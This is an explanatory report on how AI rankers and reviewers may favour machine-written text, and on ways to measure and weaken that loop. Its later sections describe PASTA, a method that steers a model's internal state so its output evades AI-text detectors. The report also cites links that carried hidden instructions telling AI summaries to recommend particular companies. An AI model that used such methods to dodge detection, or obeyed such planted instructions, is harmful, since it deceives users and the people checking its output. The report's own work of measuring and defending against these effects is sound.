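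Agreement between two detectors is weak evidence that they are right if they make the same mistakes. On one benchmark, Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that the same company's open detector had missed, but only 4% of those it had caught. General-purpose models may provide a more independent check. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the best proprietary models now match trained detectors, and one of them costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1. At that price, researchers could rescore their older samples whenever detection improves, instead of comparing new scores with those from an older detector.

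Answer accuracy is a poor warning sign, because it held steady in the simulation by Yu and colleagues while machine-written pages came to dominate the results. An operator would also need to track the exposure share and how many independent sources support each answer.

Multipliers from simulations can also give the wrong forecast for live systems. With λ = 0.8 and no outside supply, the highest multiplier in that simulation, 3.2, implies that machine-written text will settle at 71% of the pool. A multiplier of 1, roughly what the comparison for Google as a whole suggested, implies that it will die out. Yu and colleagues call for tests in live, large-scale web environments. One difference is that real sources belong to particular websites. When Allaham and Diakopoulos audited four chatbots, the 25 most-cited domains accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources.

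### Designs that could identify the loop

In the model's terms, a good test changes m but not c. A platform could randomly assign topics either to its usual AI ranker or to one with no measured preference for machine-written text, keep the assignment for several months, and then compare the machine-written share of new submissions between the two groups. Randomising individual searches would work less well, because a writer sees the combined result of many searches and would have no reason to treat one topic differently from another. Writers who post in both groups of topics would still blur the comparison.

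Employers can run similar experiments. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes one by Jabarian and Henkel, in which a firm randomly assigned 67,056 job applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the final decisions, and the AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. To study the loop, researchers would also have to tell later applicants which kind of screening to expect and compare what they wrote.

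A test of whether the loop is running would also have to count the applicants who leave. *Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment by Hardy and colleagues with roughly 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs. Requiring an interview that an AI would evaluate reduced the number who continued by about 53%, and the most qualified applicants and women were especially likely to drop out. Departures can change the mix of applications even if everyone writes as they did before. For example, if half of the applicants use a chatbot, and 30% of them leave compared with 60% of the others, the machine-written share rises from 50% to 64%.

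#### Staggered adoption

Where random assignment is impossible, researchers can compare organisations that adopt AI screening at different times. Suppose the share of applications written by machine rises from 30% to 50% at employers that adopt screening in spring, and from 30% to 44% over the same period at employers that wait until autumn. The estimated effect of AI screening is 6 percentage points, and the other 14 reflect changes that affected everyone, such as cheaper chatbots. This assumes that the share would otherwise have risen by the same amount in both groups. The estimate would be too high if the early adopters were mostly technology firms whose applicants were taking up chatbots faster anyway.

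*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) used a design of this kind, based on Google introducing its AI summaries in some places before others. Search traffic to English Wikipedia articles fell by about 5% relative to the same articles in German and French. The study didn't measure writing, but if fewer readers eventually mean fewer volunteers, there would be less independent human writing, and λ could rise even if no selector preferred machine-written text.

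#### Changing the selector or the supply

A sudden change of selector is useful for testing the loop if writers keep the same tools. ICML provided a partial example in 2026 by randomly assigning some reviewers and papers to its two policies on language models. Authors had already submitted, so they could not adapt to the assignment. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that papers switched to the policy that banned AI scored 3.31 on average on a six-point scale and had an acceptance rate of 27.0%, compared with 3.32 and 26.5% for papers under the permissive policy.

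The two groups of reviewers differed less in their use of AI than their rules did. Among randomly assigned reviewers, a detector classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. For papers with reviews from both groups, the 95% interval for the difference in score was −0.067 to 0.071. If that difference came entirely from the additional 13 percentage points of reviews with AI involvement, an effect of about half a point per such review remains possible. In reviewers' own survey responses, 22.5% reported using AI under the ban and 91.5% under the permissive policy, which would narrow the possible effect to about a tenth of a point. The average scores could also be equal because machine-written papers scored higher and human-written ones lower. The permissive policy still barred reviewers from asking a model to judge the paper, so the trial did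 not replace a human selector with an AI one.

Search companies replace their selectors more often. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, put the same 80 questions to two versions of ChatGPT, 20 times each. Version 5.3 retrieved an average of 96 different pages per question over the 20 runs, and version 5.5 retrieved 132. Version 5.5's citations also depended more on a page's position in the retrieved list. More than 40% of the retrieved pages appeared in only one of the 20 runs, so a researcher who asked each question once could easily mistake random variation for a change in how ChatGPT selects pages.

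If publishers write for ChatGPT, their pages should move towards the new criteria after an update changes how it selects pages, while pages by publishers who get few visits from ChatGPT should not. But many publishers also write with ChatGPT, so an update can change their writing tool and the selector at once. Studying publishers who write with another company's model would help separate the two effects.

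The opposite design changes the supply of text and leaves the selector alone. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) uses sudden changes in the price and ability of language models to compare verified and unverified customer reviews in a set of more than 13 million from Trustpilot. After the changes, unverified reviews became more negative and arrived in short bursts, mainly because of new model releases. In the small model, this is a change in c. Researchers could use it to estimate how much text appears because writing has become easier, then look for any further change when a platform replaces its ranker.

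#### Comparing dated texts and models

Collections of dated texts show how writing has changed, but a second comparison is needed to show why. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) examined more than 37,000 papers on language technology from the two years before and after ChatGPT's release. It also had language models improve 3,000 human-written passages. The models' edits changed words and style in broadly the same ways as the papers had changed over time, which links the trend to language models but not to AI reviewers.

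To test the link to a selector, researchers could keep old and new versions of a ranker and give both the same old and new texts. If the old ranker picks old machine-written text in 55% of pairs and new machine-written text in 65%, the text has changed in a way that suits the ranker. If the new ranker picks the old text in 65% of pairs, the ranker has changed. To test the link to the generator, they could train otherwise identical models on corpora from different years, with and without the pages that a selector favoured. Comparing commercial models from different years would be much less informative, since developers change far more than the corpus between versions.

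### Field studies that cover more than one link

The clearest field evidence on both exposure and response comes from Reddit. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang and Cui, 2026) compares ordinary Reddit communities, which Google's AI summaries can refer to, with communities marked as unsafe for work, which they can't. Ordinary search includes both. After the summaries appeared, daily comments in the ordinary communities rose by 12.0% relative to the excluded ones, and the number of commenters rose by 12.4%. After Google added AI Mode, which lets people converse with the AI summary, most of the gain disappeared for content based on personal experience.

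AI exposure can therefore change how much people write, assuming the two kinds of community would otherwise have followed the same trend. The result doesn't show that people wrote more like a machine or used chatbots more. If the extra comments were human-written, AI search increased the supply of human text, which works against the loop.

The peer-review data from Sharma and colleagues cover a different pair, authors' use of AI and the judgment of reviewers who use it. They show how such reviewers score AI-assisted papers, but not whether authors used AI because they expected their reviewers to use it too. Neither study traces the text into a training corpus or tests a model trained on it.

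### Measuring variety separately from quality

The quality of individual texts can rise while the variety across a set of texts falls. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) notes Doshi and Hauser's finding that ideas from a language model made individual stories better but more alike. In the study of scientific papers, text revised by a model had a less varied vocabulary, yet readers in a small pilot found it clearer and more exciting. A score that combined quality and variety could stay the same while both changed.

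Tripto and colleagues measure variety in three ways. Dispersion is how different the texts in a set are from one another. For meaning, they use an embedding model to calculate the similarity of each pair, counting negative values as 0. Dispersion is then

average over all pairs of (1 − similarity).

If three reviews have pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, their dispersion is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8) ÷ 3 = 0.4. Because this is an average over pairs, a larger set doesn't automatically get a higher score.

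Coverage is how much of the range of human comments a set includes. Suppose 50% of people's comments on a phone are about its price, 30% are about its battery and 20% are jokes. A machine-written set with comments about price and battery but no jokes has a coverage of 80%. A set can have high dispersion and low coverage if it contains only two very different kinds of comment. Alignment compares how often each kind of comment appears in the two sets, so a machine-written set that includes all three kinds but is almost all jokes would align poorly with the human comments.

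For categories such as tone, Tripto and colleagues use the Simpson index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each category's share. Four equally common tones give an index of 0.75. If one tone makes up 85% and the other three 5% each, the index falls to 0.27. They measure wording separately, for example by counting repeated phrases, because texts can make different points in the same style.

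The average for a whole pool can hide what is happening inside it. If the machine-written share is s, the pool's dispersion is

(1 − s)² × human dispersion + 2s(1 − s) × average difference between human and machine texts + s² × machine dispersion.

In the YouTube experiment, dispersion was 0.65 for human comments and 0.56 for a single model's comments. If the average difference between a human and a machine comment were 0.68, the dispersion of a mixed pool would rise slightly to 0.66 when 20% of the comments were machine-written, because machine comments would differ from human ones more than human comments differ from each other. It would fall to 0.60 when the machine-written share reached 80%. A stable score in the early rounds would therefore not rule out a later loss.

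To separate variety from quality, researchers can have readers rate each text without knowing its source, then compare the variety of human and machine sets with the same ratings. The sets should match in subject, length and number of texts, since some measures of wording change with the amount of text. The most useful comparison for studying the loop is between the texts the selector shows and a random sample of the same size, drawn from equally good texts in the same pool. If the selected set is less varied, selection has reduced variety in a way that quality doesn't explain.

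## Weakening the loop at each link

An intervention can stop machine-written text from sustaining its own growth without fully removing the selector's preference for it. In the small model of the loop, that growth requires λm to be greater than 1. If λ is 0.8, lowering the multiplier m from 2 to 1.2 brings λm down to 0.96, just below the threshold. No change to selectors would bring the share of machine-written text to zero, because people would still publish it for being cheap to produce.

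### Making selectors less sensitive to style

An operator can have one language model rewrite every candidate text in the same plain style before the selector judges it. The selector should see only these copies, and readers should see only the originals. If the operator published the copies or stored them as training data, it would create the uniformity it was trying to avoid.

The closest evidence comes from simulations by Zhou and colleagues, in which penalising recommenders for scoring an item and its rewrite differently removed most of the bias. An operator could test style normalisation directly by running the paired-choice test on the original texts and then on the rewritten ones. If the selector picks the machine-written version in 75% of the original pairs and 55% of the rewritten pairs, the multiplier has fallen from 3 to 1.2.

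Rewriting all the papers submitted to a conference with 10,000 submissions would cost $2,500, at the 25 cents per paper in Baumann and colleagues' test. Errors are a bigger problem. Even a grammar edit reversed one student's claim in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, and applicants never see the rewritten copy, so they can't correct it. Normalisation also leaves differences in content, such as the extra qualifications in GPT-4o's résumé summaries. It makes no sense for a fiction magazine, which has to judge the prose itself.

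Using several unrelated models helps only if their preferences differ. Suppose three judges choose independently, and each picks the machine-written text in 60% of pairs. The majority then picks it in

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 65%

of pairs, so voting strengthens the preference they share. If the judges' rates are 60%, 50% and 40%, the majority picks it in exactly 50%.

Models can share a preference even when they work very differently. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the keyword ranker and the language model both favoured the synthetic pages. Combining the two would have helped more against the deliberately false pages, which only the keyword ranker showed in any number. An operator should therefore measure each model's multiplier before combining the models. The résumé-screening vote by Xu and colleagues reduced bias, but they didn't report how well the panel judged candidates.

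People can decide the cases near the cut-off, where a preference for style changes the most outcomes. A chatbot rewrite that adds 0.45 points to a paper's score can change the decision only if the paper is within 0.45 points of the cut-off. Deciding only those papers would take people much less time than deciding all of them. Writers may also adapt less to the AI, as participants did when Goergen and colleagues told them that a person would make the final choice. But the safeguard fails if people defer to the AI's score or ask a chatbot what to decide. It also does little where people share the AI's preference, as they partly did for GPT-4's abstracts.

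### Showing a small random sample

The image-sharing site Pinterest found that a ranking model can spoil the training data for its successor. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (Liu, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) describes the system that suggests images related to the one a user is viewing. The system narrows billions of images to about 1,000 candidates, and a ranking model then sorts them. The first ranking model, trained on logs from before any ranking model was in use, made users over 30% more likely to save and click on results.

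Over the following months, the logs came to include only images that this model had ranked highly. When the engineers trained a new model on recent logs with the same inputs, it couldn't beat the one already in use. They suspected that the logged images no longer represented the full range of candidates a model has to rank.

The engineers then set aside a small percentage of traffic, for which the site showed a random sample of the candidates in random order. Each user saw unranked results only occasionally, which limited the harm from their lower quality. Models trained on this traffic performed better than models trained on the ordinary, biased logs, despite having far less data. Liu and colleagues don't report the percentage of traffic or the size of the improvement.

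A search engine could use the same method. Suppose half of the candidate pages are machine-written and the ranker has a multiplier of 2. Machine-written pages would make up 66.7% of the results in the ordinary logs and 50% of those in the random sample. If the sample were 1% of the combined logs, including it would lower the machine-written share only to 66.5%, so the company would have to train on the sample separately or give it much more weight.

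The sample also provides a live measurement of the multiplier without an outside estimate of the pool share. If 40% of the random results and 50% of the ranked results for the same searches are machine-written, the multiplier is 1.5.

Random exposure removes the influence of the previous ranking model, but it doesn't change the pool, the first retrieval stage or users' own tastes. Pinterest's case also involved images, not machine-written text. Random results could do harm in medical searches, so an operator might sample only from pages that have passed an accuracy check. An employer could interview a few qualified applicants chosen at random from those its AI rejected.

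Reserving places for human-written text would go further, but a search engine would first have to retrieve enough human-written pages to fill them. Pinterest met a similar problem in another project, when it wanted to show international users more content in their own languages. Promoting local images in the ranking did little because few of them were among the candidates. Pinterest also replaced some results with local versions of the same image, built separate candidate sets for each language and blended them into the results. Local content eventually rose from 9% to 54% of what these users saw. Building a candidate set of human-written pages would be more difficult, because authorship is much harder to identify than language.

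### Changing what writers gain from AI

Disclosure rules require writers to say when they used a model. They work poorly if honesty puts writers at a disadvantage. Readers in the Villanova study gave lower ratings to stories labelled as AI-written, and many applicants in the study by Isley and colleagues used AI despite a ban. A journal could encourage honest answers by hiding the disclosure from reviewers until they have scored the paper.

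Disclosure by writers won't reveal deliberate manipulation. Wen and colleagues cite a Microsoft report on "Summarize with AI" links that contained hidden instructions to recommend particular companies. They call for disclosure within AI answers and for outside audits of commercial influence.

Open access to the same writing tools can make selection fairer while making the texts more alike. Suppose 100 people apply for ten interviews, half of them use a chatbot, and the selector is twice as likely to pick a machine-written application. On average, the chatbot users get 6.7 of the ten interviews and the others get 3.3. If everyone uses the chatbot, the selector's preference no longer affects who gets an interview, but all 100 applications are machine-written.

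How much variety is lost depends partly on the tools people use. In Tripto and colleagues' experiment, comments from a wide mix of models varied in meaning nearly as much as people's comments did, while comments from a single model varied less. An employer could therefore offer several models, or a tool that asks questions and corrects errors but doesn't write the first draft.

Published criteria can replace writers' guesses about what an AI selects for, which were partly wrong in the experiments by Goergen and colleagues and by Almog and colleagues. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to explain the main ranking parameters of their recommender systems, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2026). But if criteria describe surface features, writers can add those features without improving the substance. If a conference announced that its AI reviewer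 rewards sections on reproducibility, it would receive more of those sections whether or not the research was reproducible. Employers could instead publish the skills they need, along with a test of how much a chatbot rewrite changes an applicant's score.

### Reducing AI-like style in the generator

Developers could also make their models' prose less recognisable. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, traced much of the AI-like style to the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They gave both kinds of model the same openings of human texts to continue. The commercial detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations as AI-written, and 9.2% of the pretrained models'. The two kinds of model received prompts in different formats, but the gap was still 31 to 90 percentage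 points when three pairs of models received identical prompts.

Their method, PASTA, edits the model's internal state while it writes. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. PASTA averages these lists for the assistant and for its pretrained version, then takes the difference as a direction, v. At each step, it changes the internal state x to

x − α(x · v)v,

where α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 1, this removes everything in x that points along v. The method needs no retraining, and Anand and colleagues estimated the direction from only 25 examples.

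Removing the chosen direction lowered Pangram's detection rate by 73 to 98 percentage points for seven of 11 models, by 36 points for another and by less than 10 for the remaining three. Removing random directions had almost no effect. However, the researchers had used Pangram to choose which direction to remove, and other detectors' rates usually fell much less.

A language-model judge rated the edited text somewhat less fluent and relevant than the assistants' ordinary output. The loss may be larger than average for the models where the method worked best, because the average covers five models, including two whose style the method barely changed.

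Anand and colleagues tested detectors, not AI selectors, so it is unclear whether a selector would favour the edited text less. The method also makes AI text harder to filter out of training data. Pangram flagged 99.8% of one Llama model's ordinary output but only about 27% after the edit, so a corpus builder using Pangram would miss nearly three-quarters of the edited text.

### Marking machine-written text

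Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of text generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

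A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. China, South Korea, India and some US states are also developing or enforcing rules on AI-generated material, according to The Nation Thailand's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2* (2026).

The EU's marking duty doesn't cover systems that only select or rank existing content, so it doesn't address the selectors' preferences. It also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. A separate duty requires publishers to put a visible label on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, unless it has had substantive human review or editorial control. Ordinary product descriptions don't need a label if they make no claims about health, safety or sustainability, according to PPC Land (2026).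 Most advertisements like those in the tests by Laurito and colleagues would therefore carry no visible sign of AI authorship.

Provenance records show where a file came from and how people or software changed it. The code requires digitally signed, time-stamped records for most media, and IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets this description. Plain text can't carry such metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone for text longer than 200 tokens, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

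A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices. OpenAI's version, textGrain, uses a secret key to influence which words the model picks, and a detector with the same key looks for the pattern. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector finds about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages (Rijo, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, 2026). Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced detection from about 92% to 66% (Business Today, *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*, 2026). The method also works less well on short, mathematical and translated text. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

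Watermark coverage is also uneven. OpenAI is adding watermarks for ChatGPT users in the EU, while developers elsewhere can turn them on for some models. Anthropic said it would mark text from all new models worldwide, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*. OpenAI initially lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use its detector. The code requires companies to make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027.

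Filtering by watermark alone would remove only some of the machine-written text from a training corpus. Suppose 30% of crawled pages are machine-written, half of those come from services that add watermarks, and detectors find 66% of the marked pages. Removing the detected pages would lower the machine-written share only to about 22%.

### Filtering, dating and buying text

Other detectors look for AI-like writing and don't need a watermark. They can miss most text from the newest models, as Pangram did with GPT-6 Astra's proofs, and checking a whole crawl is expensive. One general-purpose model costs $27 per 1,000 documents, or $27 million for a billion pages.

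Filtering AI text out of a training corpus also removes human writing that the detector wrongly flags. How often this happens depends on the detector and the text. Graphite's detectors wrongly flagged under 2% of articles from before ChatGPT, but Visokay and colleagues' main detector flagged 28.5% of old bilingual pages. Unless corpus builders correct for such differences, filtering could remove a disproportionate amount of writing from multilingual communities.

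A false flag does far more harm when it leads to an accusation against a person. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 student essays, of which 2% are machine-written, and it catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones. It flags 180 machine-written essays and 98 human-written ones, so if every flag leads to an accusation, 35% of the accusations are false. If half of the essays were machine-written, about 1% would be false.

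Non-native writers can face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged because some detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often rely on common words. An average error rate can hide this. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 6% of non-native writers and 0.5% of native writers, and one writer in ten is non-native. The average is only about 1%, but non-native writers receive 57% of the false flags. The published averages above don't separate the two groups, so institutions should ask for separate figures. They should also never treat a flag as proof.

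Yu and colleagues propose checking pages before they enter a search index, using perplexity filters or "provenance graphs" to flag fluent pages that cite few sources. They tested neither idea. A perplexity filter could penalise plain human writing, and a publisher could pass a citation check by adding irrelevant links.

Web snapshots from before 2023 are a more dependable source of human writing. Visokay and colleagues found almost no machine-written text in crawls made before 2022. Builders should use the crawl date, since a publisher can put a false date on a page. Old snapshots can serve as the reference data that limited the effect of selection in the retraining simulations. But they contain nothing about later events, so they will cover a smaller share of useful knowledge each year.

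Paid human writing can fill some of those gaps, but not at web scale. At ten cents a word, a text collection about a thousandth of the size of FineWeb-Edu, or a billion words, would cost $100 million. Paid writers may also use chatbots, as some of Almog and colleagues' participants probably did even when they expected a human grader. A buyer could reduce chatbot use by paying for interviews, local reporting or product tests that require evidence of work away from the keyboard.

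### Where to start

Randomised exposure has the strongest evidence because it improved models in a working service. Researchers have tested the recommender penalties and the effect of reference data on repeated selection only in simulations, and the résumé vote and PASTA only in the laboratory. The case for style normalisation, published criteria and provenance graphs rests mainly on reasoning.

A search operator should begin with a small random sample, which measures the ranker's preference and supplies better training data. Next, it should test every new ranker on the same pairs of human-written and machine-written texts before release. If the multiplier is still well above 1, the operator can try style normalisation or add a ranker with the opposite preference. Removing pages because a detector flags them should come last.

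An employer or journal should first have people decide the cases near the cut-off and check a few randomly chosen rejections. It should then publish its criteria and give all writers access to the same tools. Style normalisation is worth adding only if a trial shows that it reduces the bias without changing what applicants or authors wrote.

A corpus builder should first preserve old snapshots and record when and where it collected each new page, because it can't reliably reconstruct that information later. It should then run pairs of original and rewritten pages through its quality classifier and correct any preference for the rewrites. Watermarks and detectors can help it decide how much weight to give recent pages. It should spend money on new human writing mainly on subjects where the old snapshots are out of date.
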